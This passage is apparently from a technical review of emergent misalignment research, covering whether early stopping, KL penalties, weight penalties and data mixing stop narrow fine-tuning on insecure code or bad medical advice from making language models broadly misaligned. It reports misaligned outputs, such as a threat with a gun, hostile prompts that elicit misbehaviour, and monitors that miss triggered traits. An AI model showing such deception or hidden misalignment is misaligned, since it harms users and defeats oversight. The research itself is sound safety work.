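The open models came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families and ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of them with rank-32 LoRA for about 40 steps, once on insecure code and once on secure code as a control. They repeated this with a second random seed, but the alignment results for one model's second run are missing, which leaves 23 runs.

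The test for misalignment used 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, power seeking and self-preservation. Each model completed each sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each model's 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. In one sentence, which begins with someone betraying the speaker's trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship after it was trained on secure code, but confront the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code.

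A run counted as misaligned if the insecure-code model scored significantly lower than its secure-code control (p < 0.05, so a gap that large would be rare if the two were equally aligned). Seven of the 23 runs met this criterion: both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, both runs of Qwen3-235B, and one run each of three other models. Six of the seven remained significant after correcting for the 23 tests.

For these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein searched for the latest checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control. They measured the task separately, with a score S for the security of the code the model wrote, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code:

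$$\text{task progress} = \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{end}}}$$

| Model | Seed | Final gap in alignment score | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
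| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the last safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the finished model's skill, and the average over all seven was 93%. Seven runs of five models are a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, five successes out of seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 96%.

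In the clearest case, DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, the alignment gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply, when the model had little of the task left to learn. For Qwen3-235B, the safe stopping point depended heavily on the seed. One run was safe until step 24, but the other only until step 12, when it still had a quarter of the task to learn. Using the first run's stopping step for the second would have left a developer with a misaligned model.

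Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining, which here means continuing to train after the skill has levelled off. The models saw each example only once, so they were not overtrained in the usual sense of repeating the data until the model memorises it.

The researchers had no GPT-4o checkpoints to test, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so they tried a lower learning rate instead. How much the finished GPT-4o appeared to have changed depended on the test. Compared with its secure-code control, it scored 23 percentage points lower on a test of deception and 13 points lower on the 240 sentences. It scored only 1 point lower on a test of refusing harmful requests, so someone who monitored refusals alone would hardly have noticed a change.

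### What a "safe" checkpoint is

A checkpoint may be worse than its control even when the difference is not statistically significant. The finished DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run with seed 100 scored 1.34 points below its control, a wider gap than in either Qwen3-235B run, but it counted as free of misalignment because the p-value was 0.205. A Llama-3.1-70B run with a gap of 0.99 also counted as free of misalignment, at p = 0.051, while a Qwen3-30B-Base run with a gap of 1.00 counted as misaligned.

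These p-values give a rough estimate of how large a gap the test could miss. For the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run with seed 100, they imply a standard error of about 1.06 points, so a gap of up to about 2 points would have passed. If all 720 scores on each side had been compared, the standard error on a ten-point scale could not have exceeded 0.26. Most of the completions must therefore be missing from the comparison, probably because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded answers in code. The same calculation for seed 200, which is in the table, gives a standard error of 0.89. If the checkpoint at step 36 was equally noisy, it could have had a gap of 1.7 points and still counted as safe. The finished model's gap was 2.29 points.

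The search also favours late checkpoints. It works backwards from the end of the run and accepts the first checkpoint without a significant difference, so a late checkpoint can pass because of one lucky sample, even if a checkpoint from earlier in training failed. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh completions would guard against this. An equivalence test would be better still, since it requires evidence that the gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

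In another test in the same paper, the control version of DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on secure code, also gave misaligned completions (a score of 3 or less) 22% of the time. With 720 completions from each model, a rise from 22% to 26% would not be statistically significant. If the three completions of each sentence are so alike that they should count as one, a rise to 29% would not be significant either.

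Controls are necessary because fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions and found some broad misalignment, though less than with the most down-voted answers. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with stronger initial alignment lost more of it, but initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code versions and the secure-code controls (a correlation of −0.15, p = 0.50). The better-aligned models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, so their larger loss of alignment is weaker evidence that emergent misalignment is a kind of forgetting.

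Even a perfect score would leave some risk. Suppose that none of a checkpoint's 720 completions is misaligned. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is

$$(1 - p)^{720}$$

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/720, or 0.4%. The test therefore can't exclude a rate of 0.4% with 95% confidence, and at that rate a model would give about 4,000 misaligned answers to a million such prompts. If each sentence counts only once, the limit is 3/240, or 1.25%. Both limits apply only to prompts like those in the test.

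### Truthfulness falls on a different schedule

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the same analysis with TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Thirteen runs ended significantly less truthful than their controls, compared with seven that ended misaligned on the 240 sentences. In 11 of the 13, the last safe checkpoint had at least 93% of the task skill. The average was 99% across those 11 runs and 84% across all 13.

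The failures led them to distinguish two patterns of learning. In "solve-then-generalize" learning, the model masters the narrow task first, and the wider change comes only with further training. In "generalize-first" learning, the model learns something general from the start, such as a tendency to deceive, and the narrow task is a special case of it. They regard these as the ends of a spectrum.

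The two generalize-first cases are DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 and Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100. The DeepSeek run's last safe checkpoint was at step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the task, and its truthfulness and code security fell together (correlation 0.89). The Llama run was safe only until step 12, before it had made any measurable progress on the task. The third premise fails for both runs because the trait arrives with the task, so no checkpoint has learned the task without the trait.

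In the table of safe steps, the DeepSeek run's last safe step is 36. A developer who tested only the 240 sentences would have kept that checkpoint as safe, although the model had been significantly less truthful than its control at every checkpoint after step 3. So the two patterns describe how a run behaves on a particular test, not a type of model. They are also assigned only after the run, and Schreiber and Goldstein don't know what determines which pattern a run will follow, so a developer can't use them to decide in advance whether early stopping will work.

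Several of the 11 successes are weak evidence for early stopping. In seven of them the last safe step was 31 or later, and in two of those it was step 40, practically the end of the run. If a model's drop in truthfulness is only just significant at the final step, it will often fall just short of significance one checkpoint earlier, and the search counts that as a success.

Truthfulness followed progress on the training task more closely than general alignment did. Among the affected runs, the median correlation with task progress was 0.85 for TruthfulQA and close to zero for the 240 sentences. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours closer in meaning to the training task change first. Writing insecure code without telling the user is a kind of dishonesty, so truthfulness would suffer before attitudes to violence. OpenAI's experiments fit this order. When Wang and colleagues tested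 a broad set of behaviours during training, the score for code vulnerabilities rose above its baseline slightly before the others.

### Medical advice leaves no window

If closeness to the task matters, early stopping should work less well when the training data resemble the test. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned on the 240 sentences. Eleven had a safe checkpoint, but only at step 4 or earlier, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had none.

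| Model | Last safe step | Fall in training loss by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 1 | 4.4% |

On average, the 11 models reached 38.6% progress before misalignment appeared, and none reached 90%. Progress in the medical runs is the share of the total fall in training loss, not skill at giving bad advice. A model might give mostly bad advice long before its loss stops falling, so the 38.6% is not comparable with the 93% for insecure code. The step numbers are comparable, and by that measure too misalignment appeared earlier with medical advice (steps 1 to 4) than with code (steps 8 to 36).

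Part of this misalignment may come directly from the trained task. One of the eight categories concerns human safety and welfare, and a model trained to be reckless about patients' safety should do badly on it even without a broader change in its behaviour. Truthfulness declined later. Seven of the 12 models ended less truthful than their controls, and six of those had a safe checkpoint, at 88.1% progress on average. Four of the six had one at 90% progress or more. Schreiber and Goldstein report that share as 67%, but it is 57% if DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which had no safe checkpoint, counts as a failure.

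The paper suggests that such a model could write convincing bad advice for medical students to criticise, then grade their answers truthfully. In its experiments, however, Qwen3-235B stayed truthful until step 20 but was misaligned on the 240 sentences after step 4, so the truthful grader would already have acquired some other bad dispositions.

### Early-stopped models under hostile instructions

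A checkpoint that appears safe might lack the trait, or it might have the trait without showing it on ordinary prompts. To find out which, Schreiber and Goldstein added instructions designed to bring out misbehaviour, some openly hostile and some related to code. They tested four versions each of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B (original, secure-code, early-stopped and fully trained), with 240 completions for each combination of version and instruction.

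Under one hostile instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained version. Under the code-related instructions, the secure-code version gave misaligned completions more often than the early-stopped version (60–64% compared with 36–45%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52–53% and far above the secure-code version's 21–27%.

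Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping prevented the misalignment from forming in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only suppressed its expression in Qwen3-235B. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) interprets the result the same way. The conclusion is better supported for Qwen3-235B, whose early-stopped version had roughly three quarters of the extra misalignment that full training on insecure code produced. The early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had about a quarter under the hostile instruction. That is a real improvement, but its nine-point gap from the control gives a p-value just under 0.05, so this checkpoint would narrowly fail the criterion used to choose safe checkpoints.

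The Qwen3-235B result is what we would expect from Example C, where the log-odds of a bad answer rise well before the answers change. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with three proposed remedies other than early stopping. Contextual triggers could still elicit misalignment after it had disappeared from the standard evaluations.

### Measuring the probability of a harmful answer

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and on insecure code, with five seeds, and tested a checkpoint every ten steps. At each checkpoint they measured how often the model wrote insecure code for 100 new requests, how often it gave misaligned answers to their eight questions (1,000 samples each), and the log-probability it gave to a fixed harmful choice. In one version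 of the last test, the prompt ends partway through an answer about an unhappy marriage, where the next word could recommend either a therapist or a hitman.

In both the secure and the insecure runs, the log-probability of the harmful choice changed quickly at first. The runs diverged only after about 40 steps, when the log-probability kept rising in the insecure runs and levelled off or fell in the secure ones. Their coding behaviour had diverged earlier.

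This is probably the best evidence for the third premise. If the trait had grown in proportion to the task throughout, as in Example C, the log-probabilities in the two kinds of run should have begun to separate in the first steps, along with the coding behaviour. But both kinds of run changed rapidly early on, which could have hidden a small difference, so the trait may have begun somewhat before step 40.

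Betley and colleagues nevertheless doubt that early stopping would work. Their reasoning is hard to follow, because they describe task skill and misalignment as "closely intertwined" in the introduction and "not tightly coupled" in the results. The curves do give some reason for doubt, because task performance kept improving after step 40. Stopping there would have left this model less skilled at the task, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost finished learning the task at its last safe step.

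The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the log-probability of the harmful choice reached a plateau when training continued beyond one pass through the data. In this model, then, the misalignment developed during an ordinary single pass and did not keep getting worse with further passes, so "overtraining" describes it poorly.

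### Task skill levels off before training loss does

Zhang and colleagues appear to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because misalignment in most of their experiments rose as the training loss fell. In their learning-rate experiment on risky financial advice, they tried 29 schedules, and none produced a model that was meaningfully better aligned at an equal or lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues scored the alignment of their training runs out of 100 on a set of harmfulness questions. When one run had both a lower loss and a higher alignment score than another, the difference in alignment was at most 14.4 points with 24 questions, 4.1 points with 100, and 1.5 points with all 320. Over the full set, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the schedules may have led to much the same solution, so the experiment doesn't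 prove that no better solution exists.

The two findings are compatible if task skill levels off while the loss continues to fall. Suppose a model writes insecure code with probability 77%, 95% and 99% at successive checkpoints. Its skill rises by 18 points and then by only 4, but the loss on that choice shrinks by a factor of five both times, from 0.26 to 0.05 and then to 0.01. If misalignment depends on the logarithm of the loss, as it roughly did in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it grows by the same amount in both intervals. A developer who stops at 95% would then avoid half of the total growth and lose almost no skill.

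On this reading, Schreiber and Goldstein found that a model can learn most of the skill without becoming misaligned, but Zhang and colleagues found that it can't reach the lowest loss that way. Early stopping therefore means accepting a higher loss, which is consistent with all 29 schedules. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well their models had learned to give risky advice, so their results can't show how much of that skill a model with a higher loss would lack.

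The reconciliation is plausible but unproven. The loss on real text doesn't shrink towards zero as in this example, because many answers are acceptable and the model can't predict the exact wording. It can also level off early. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical run of Qwen3-235B, 92% of the total fall in loss had happened by step 20. If DeepSeek-V3.1's loss on insecure code had also nearly levelled off by step 8, the fall in loss could hardly explain the sharp drop in alignment that followed. Schreiber and Goldstein recorded the training loss but reported only task progress for the code runs. Plotting alignment against loss for those checkpoints would test the explanation directly.

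The choice of data also accounts for some of the apparent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues ran their schedules on financial advice, which is closer to medical advice than to code. Schreiber and Goldstein found no useful window with medical advice either.

### Hallucination before malice

Behaviours close to the task may also give an early warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and mathematical datasets, each with a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each one from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice.

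In the medical runs on misaligned data, the hallucination score rose from the second step and peaked at about 95. Malice appeared at steps 14 to 16, about 3% to 4% of the way through training. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. Both scores stayed near zero on the normal data.

The size of hallucination's lead over malice is unclear. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives it as 18 to 22 checkpoints, which at two steps each would be 36 to 44 steps. But if hallucination began at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16, the lead was 12 to 14 steps, or 6 to 7 checkpoints. The larger figure may refer to later points on the curves. A developer who planned to stop after the first sign of hallucination would need to know which figure is right.

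Rising hallucination can also be a false alarm. In the mathematical runs, hallucination rose above 60 while malice stayed below 1, so stopping at the first sign of hallucination would have ended those runs early for no benefit. In the medical runs, the models were trained to do something close to making up facts, so the early rise in hallucination may just be the model learning its task. Park and colleagues did not measure task skill separately or test early stopping, so their study shows the order in which two bad traits appeared, but not whether a model could learn the task without either.

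### When training continues

If a trait can develop along several directions, blocking the fastest one may only delay it. For example, in *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice, which made 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts misaligned after one epoch. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into many separate features, they identified 20 features that control this misalignment. They then added a penalty to the loss for moving any of these features in the harmful direction.

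A moderate penalty reduced misalignment after one epoch from 40% to 21%, and the model still gave incorrect financial advice about as often as before. A much stronger penalty reduced misalignment to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, the misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. One penalised model reached about 32% misalignment after two epochs, not far below the 40% that the unpenalised model had reached after one. The blocking penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 penalised features had not come back. Other features were having a similar effect. When they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, misalignment fell to 0%, so the changes causing it were at or before that layer. Adding newly discovered features to the penalty reduced the misalignment again but did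 not remove it.

In the terms of the linear theory, training could produce the trait by a fast route and at least one slower one. Early stopping would have done little about the fast route, which produced 40% misalignment within one epoch. Once the penalty had blocked that route, the length of the run mattered a great deal, because the slower routes needed more training. Early stopping was therefore useful in this experiment as an addition to the penalty.

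A sudden, recognisable change in the weights at the onset of misalignment would make it easier to choose when to stop. Turner and colleagues had reported such a transition in a very small LoRA adapter, whose weights changed direction sharply during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, they trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the alternating sequence starting with safe advice.

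The experiments reproduced the misalignment but did not find a reliable transition. The rank-1 adapter changed direction sharply at around step 200 of the first phase, but the model's answers did not change at the same time, and nothing comparable happened in the later phases. A developer who used such a turn to decide when to stop training would have stopped at a point unrelated to the model's behaviour.

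Rao and colleagues also found an effect of answer length that matters for any comparison of two datasets. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to repair the misaligned model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so much of the apparent repair had come from the length of the answers rather than their content.

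This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's repair of a misaligned model with 120 examples of secure code, which seemed to show that the original good behaviour was still intact. It is also a reason to check answer lengths in the checkpoint experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein, like Betley and colleagues, date the onset of misalignment by comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. If the answers in the two datasets differ in length, that difference could account for part of the gap between the models and shift the apparent onset.

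## Choosing where to stop, and penalties that could replace stopping

Early stopping works only if someone can tell when to stop, which is the fourth premise of the argument. The usual signal, loss on held-out data, isn't enough to tell them, because a model that misbehaves everywhere may fit held-out examples from the training domain as well as a model that misbehaves only in that domain.

Example A shows why. Every training prompt has a common feature of size 1 and a code feature of size 2, and the target is 1. A model with weight 0.5 on the code feature alone fits every training and validation example exactly, and so does a model with weight 1 on the common feature alone. Prompts from outside the training domain have only the common feature, so the first model outputs 0 on them and the second outputs 1. More validation data from the training domain would not distinguish the two models.

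Mixing ordinary conversation into a language model's fine-tuning data can reduce misalignment outside the training domain without reducing it within that domain. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice, once as usual and once with a small share of ordinary conversation mixed in. Both models gave misaligned answers to about 52% of held-out medical questions. On general questions, the rate was 19.8% after the usual training and 1.5% after training on the mixture.

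In-domain measurements can still help a developer decide when to stop. Misalignment tends to grow as the loss falls, so a developer can limit the risk by ending the run once the model is good enough at the task, instead of waiting for the lowest validation loss. However, this doesn't detect whether the model has become misaligned.

### Behavioural tests on unrelated prompts

The obvious way to choose a stopping point is to test the model on prompts unrelated to the training data, but this takes a lot of testing. In Schreiber and Goldstein's set-up, testing eight checkpoints of one run and eight of its control takes 11,520 graded completions. The control also requires a second training run on a harmless version of the same data, and a customer with a real dataset may not have a harmless version.

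The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini scored the same 100 completions from 0 to 10, their scores differed by 2.27 points on average, which is more than the final alignment gap in four of the seven misaligned runs. Claude Haiku gave 94% of the completions the same score in all three repeats. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of the completions either a 0 or a 10, while Claude Haiku did so for 39%. A single judge can therefore compare a model with its control reasonably well, but a pass mark set with one judge is of little use with another.

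The choice of prompts matters more. On GPT-4o, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions was 32 points for a question about the model's wish and 2 points for one about an unwanted husband. Testing a single trait can also miss affected runs. Of the 15 runs on open models that became either misaligned or less truthful than their controls, only five became both. Running more tests helps but also produces more false alarms. With five tests at eight checkpoints and a 5% threshold, a model no different from its control would fail about two of the 40 comparisons by chance. Ordinary prompts will not catch a trait that appears only with a particular trigger, as in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues.

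### Movement along a trait direction

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to monitor the model's weights. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, obtain a direction for a trait by fine-tuning one copy of a model towards it and another towards its opposite, then subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's. A high cosine similarity between this direction and the weight change in a new run warns that the model may be acquiring the trait, without requiring any generated text. Schreiber and Goldstein consider the method promising for choosing checkpoints automatically, but note that the evidence so far comes only from 7-billion-parameter models. It also requires access to the weights, which closed fine-tuning services don't give.

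Drake and Eberstadt did something similar with activations. They ran a fixed set of texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the change in activations, and computed the cosine between that average and their persona direction. After LoRA training on insecure code, the cosine was +0.11 for the instruct model and +0.15 for the base model. After LoRA training on secure code, it was about zero. Full fine-tuning on insecure code, which hardly produced the trait, gave −0.10 and −0.07.

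This signal may be more sensitive than behaviour. In one of their LoRA runs on insecure code, the instruct model gave misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time, the same as its secure-code control, but its activations had moved about three times as far along the persona direction. In Example C, too, the logit moves long before the answers change. But nobody trained the instruct model further to see whether misalignment followed, so the shift in its activations could be a false alarm.

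The measurement has two serious weaknesses. One is that the result depends on the texts used. The measurements above used the same answers from which Drake and Eberstadt built the direction. On 200 answers from the original instruct model to other questions, LoRA training of the base model on insecure code still gave a positive cosine. For the instruct model, however, the cosine was negative at every LoRA rank (−0.03 to −0.08) and lower still for full fine-tuning (−0.21). An alarm set to go off above zero would not have gone off for that model. The order of the methods was the same on both sets of texts, so the measurement is useful for comparing a run with a harmless control but not as an absolute reading.

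The other is that different datasets produce the trait along different directions, as Li and colleagues also found. After correcting for the uneven spread of activations, Drake and Eberstadt found that the direction from insecure code had a cosine of 0.27 with the direction from bad medical advice and 0.03 with the one from risky financial advice. Directions from different seeds on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. A developer who monitored the code direction would therefore see very little of a trait learned from financial advice. Drake and Eberstadt also tried building the direction from the training text in advance, but none of these directions induced misalignment more than a random direction did.

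A sensible compromise would be to measure activations at every checkpoint and use behavioural tests only at those where the run starts to diverge from its control. The chosen checkpoint then needs a test on fresh prompts.

### A smaller learning rate

In linear theory, lowering the learning rate should have the same effect as stopping early, because both reduce the training time. Schreiber and Goldstein tried this on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service gave them no checkpoints. They had first tried to create checkpoints by fine-tuning on successive slices of the data, but small slices had no measurable effect and large ones skipped past the change they were looking for. With a learning rate 0.03 times the default, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its alignment gap from the secure-code model fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56.

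The 76.5% figure may be too high. Elsewhere in the same paper, the gap for GPT-4o on this benchmark is 13.4 percentage points, which would be 1.34 on a ten-point scale. A fall from 1.34 to 0.56 is a reduction of 58%. Either way, some misalignment remained, and the result comes from only one learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that trying several rates would remove 85–95% of the misalignment, but they extrapolate this from open models.

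GPT-4o learned almost all of the skill of writing insecure code in the first 3% of the training time, so the default settings must train it far beyond that point, at least on this dataset. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its optimizer, so it is hard to say whether the remaining 97% changed the weights a lot or only a little.

A run stopped at step 8 with batches of 128 has used 1,024 examples, while a run with a lower learning rate uses the whole dataset and so depends less on which examples come first. But each learning rate needs a new run, whereas a single run can save many checkpoints with little extra compute. A lower rate also gives no protection without a test of the finished model, because the right rate is as hard to know in advance as the right stopping step.

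### A penalty on distance from the original weights

The near-equivalence with ridge regression suggests another substitute, a charge on the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

Drake and Eberstadt added this penalty to full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code:

| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12% |
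| 0.0001 | 0.75% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% |

Over the same range, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 0%, and the share of coherent answers rose from 59% to 99%. The strongest penalty therefore eliminated the narrow skill, while broad misalignment stayed near its lowest level.

This experiment couldn't show whether a norm penalty works, because full fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost no misalignment even without one. Drake and Eberstadt were testing whether full fine-tuning avoids misalignment only because it can make large changes to the weights, in which case penalising large changes should bring the misalignment out. The penalty had little or no effect. The model gave nine misaligned answers in 800 at the strongest penalty and one in 800 without it. That difference would be unusual by chance (p is about 0.01), but only coherent answers could be counted as misaligned,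 and the penalised model gave many more of them. Full fine-tuning on good medical advice also produced 1.0% misaligned answers. The test used one seed and had no secure-code control.

To test the penalty as a defence, researchers would have to apply it where misalignment does appear, such as in LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code or full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They could then plot misalignment against task skill, with one curve for a range of penalties and another for the checkpoints of an unpenalised run. If the linear theory carries over, the two curves should nearly coincide.

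There is some reason to expect both curves to be poor. Soligo and colleagues found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one, and Kaczér and colleagues report that it also takes a smaller change in the weights. If so, a penalty on the size of the change would favour the general solution, and so would stopping early, to the extent that it acts as the same penalty.

### A KL penalty on the training data

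Developers can also penalise changes in the model's output probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀ is the original model. A KL penalty adds this quantity, multiplied by a strength λ, to the loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) described the effect of a KL penalty in reinforcement learning as akin to early stopping. They trained language models to score well with an imperfect reward model, and checked the results with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given KL distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They warned that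 this result might be sensitive to their settings.

A simple case shows how this can happen in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose every example demonstrates the bad one of two answers. Let p be its current probability, p₀ its original probability, and m the amount by which training has raised its logit. The penalised loss is −log p + λ KL(p‖p₀), and its derivative with respect to m is (1 − p)(λmp − 1). Training therefore comes to rest where

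$$\lambda\, m\, p = 1$$

or, once p is close to 1, at about m = 1/λ. In Example C, a penalty of 0.26 ends the run at m = 4, with 6% misbehaviour outside the domain, and a penalty of 0.083 ends it at m = 12, with 40%. These are exactly the models that early stopping would have saved at those points. The penalty sets how far training goes, but each unit of in-domain change still brings 0.3 units of outside change. Its one advantage is that nobody has to watch the run, since the model stays at that point however long training continues.

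Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty of this kind, computed on the fine-tuning examples themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA and asked it Betley's eight questions in three formats each, along with 30 held-out questions from the training domain. The columns give the percentage of misaligned answers:

| λ | Code data, general questions | Code data, in domain | Medical data, general questions | Medical data, in domain |
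| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

For insecure code, a light penalty removed 87% of the general misalignment and barely reduced the trained behaviour. For medical advice, the same penalty removed about half of the misalignment, and removing 92% also removed nearly a third of the trained behaviour. Early stopping also worked better on code than on medical advice, as one would expect if the two methods are closely related. But these are single runs, and Kaczér and colleagues didn't test checkpoints of the unpenalised run, so it's unclear whether the penalty works any better than early stopping. The formula for m also can't be relied on to choose the penalty's strength, since a penalty of 0.1 reduced the real model's trained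 behaviour far more than one would expect from the two-answer case.

The penalty also holds back some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with swapped symbols, such as + for multiplication and × for addition. It reached 30% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 0% with a KL penalty of 0.1. On questions in Faroese, a language the original model had seen little of, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty probably hurt only the arithmetic because the original model was confident of a different answer there, which is when a KL penalty is most severe.

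The same group used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. Accuracy started at 66% and ended at 91% without a KL penalty, and at 88%, 78% and 61% with penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. A stronger penalty gave a less trained model, which fits the description by Gao and colleagues, but the experiment could not test that description because it had no separate measure of unwanted behaviour.

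### A KL penalty on other prompts

Early stopping limits each direction of change according to how quickly training learns it, regardless of the behaviour it produces. A KL penalty computed on prompts from other domains instead lets the developer specify which behaviour to preserve.

Example A again makes the difference exact. Take a common feature of size 2 and a code feature of size 1, for which the outside change is 0.8 times the in-domain change at every moment of ordinary training. Now add a penalty on the squared change in output on outside prompts, which is what a KL penalty amounts to when changes are small. With weights u on the common feature and v on the code feature, the loss is

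$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2u - v)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2u)^2$$

Its minimum is at u = 0 and v = 1, where the model has learned the task completely and its answers to outside prompts have not changed. No stopping time or penalty on the size of the weights reaches that point.

Under gradient flow, the outside change first rises to 0.40 at t = 0.36, when the model has made 60% of the in-domain change. By t = 5, the outside change has fallen to 0.05 and the model has made 96% of the in-domain change. With this kind of penalty, stopping early would leave in place outside change that longer training mostly removes.

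Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found something similar when they compared seven methods in an Alignment Forum post. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to confine the harm to medical questions. A KL penalty on these examples gave a better trade-off than more elaborate methods, which included projecting the task gradient away from the gradient on the same examples, penalising changes in internal representations, and two variants of LoRA. Training longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further.

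A weakness of this approach is that the penalty protects only behaviour that the chosen prompts represent. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which every answer a user proposed was correct. The model became better at arithmetic but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including in medicine and geography. On the divisor problems, only examples in which the assistant corrects a user's answer to such a problem prevented this, and corrections about capital cities did not. In terms of Example A, the penalised prompts have to contain the feature through which the change would spread. The results in this second experiment varied a lot from run to run.

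The penalty also protects only while it is being applied. Kaczér and colleagues report a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model kept narrow by KL regularization becomes broadly misaligned after very little further training without it. A developer who hands over such a model for more fine-tuning can't rely on the earlier penalty.

### Mixing in ordinary data

A developer can also add ordinary examples to the training set, which gives the model a reason to behave well outside the domain. The table compares this with other defences that Kaczér and colleagues applied to the 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are averages over datasets of bad code, legal, medical and security answers, relative to ordinary fine-tuning except in the last column:

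| Defence | General misalignment removed | Trained behaviour kept | Incoherent answers to general questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 100% | 18% |
| KL penalty on training data, λ = 0.1 | 92% | 49% | 1% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 2% | 101% | 18% |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 97% | 53% | 4% |
| Prompt asking for an evil assistant during training | 42% | 93% | 14% |
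| 5% random ordinary data | 87% | 99% | 18% |
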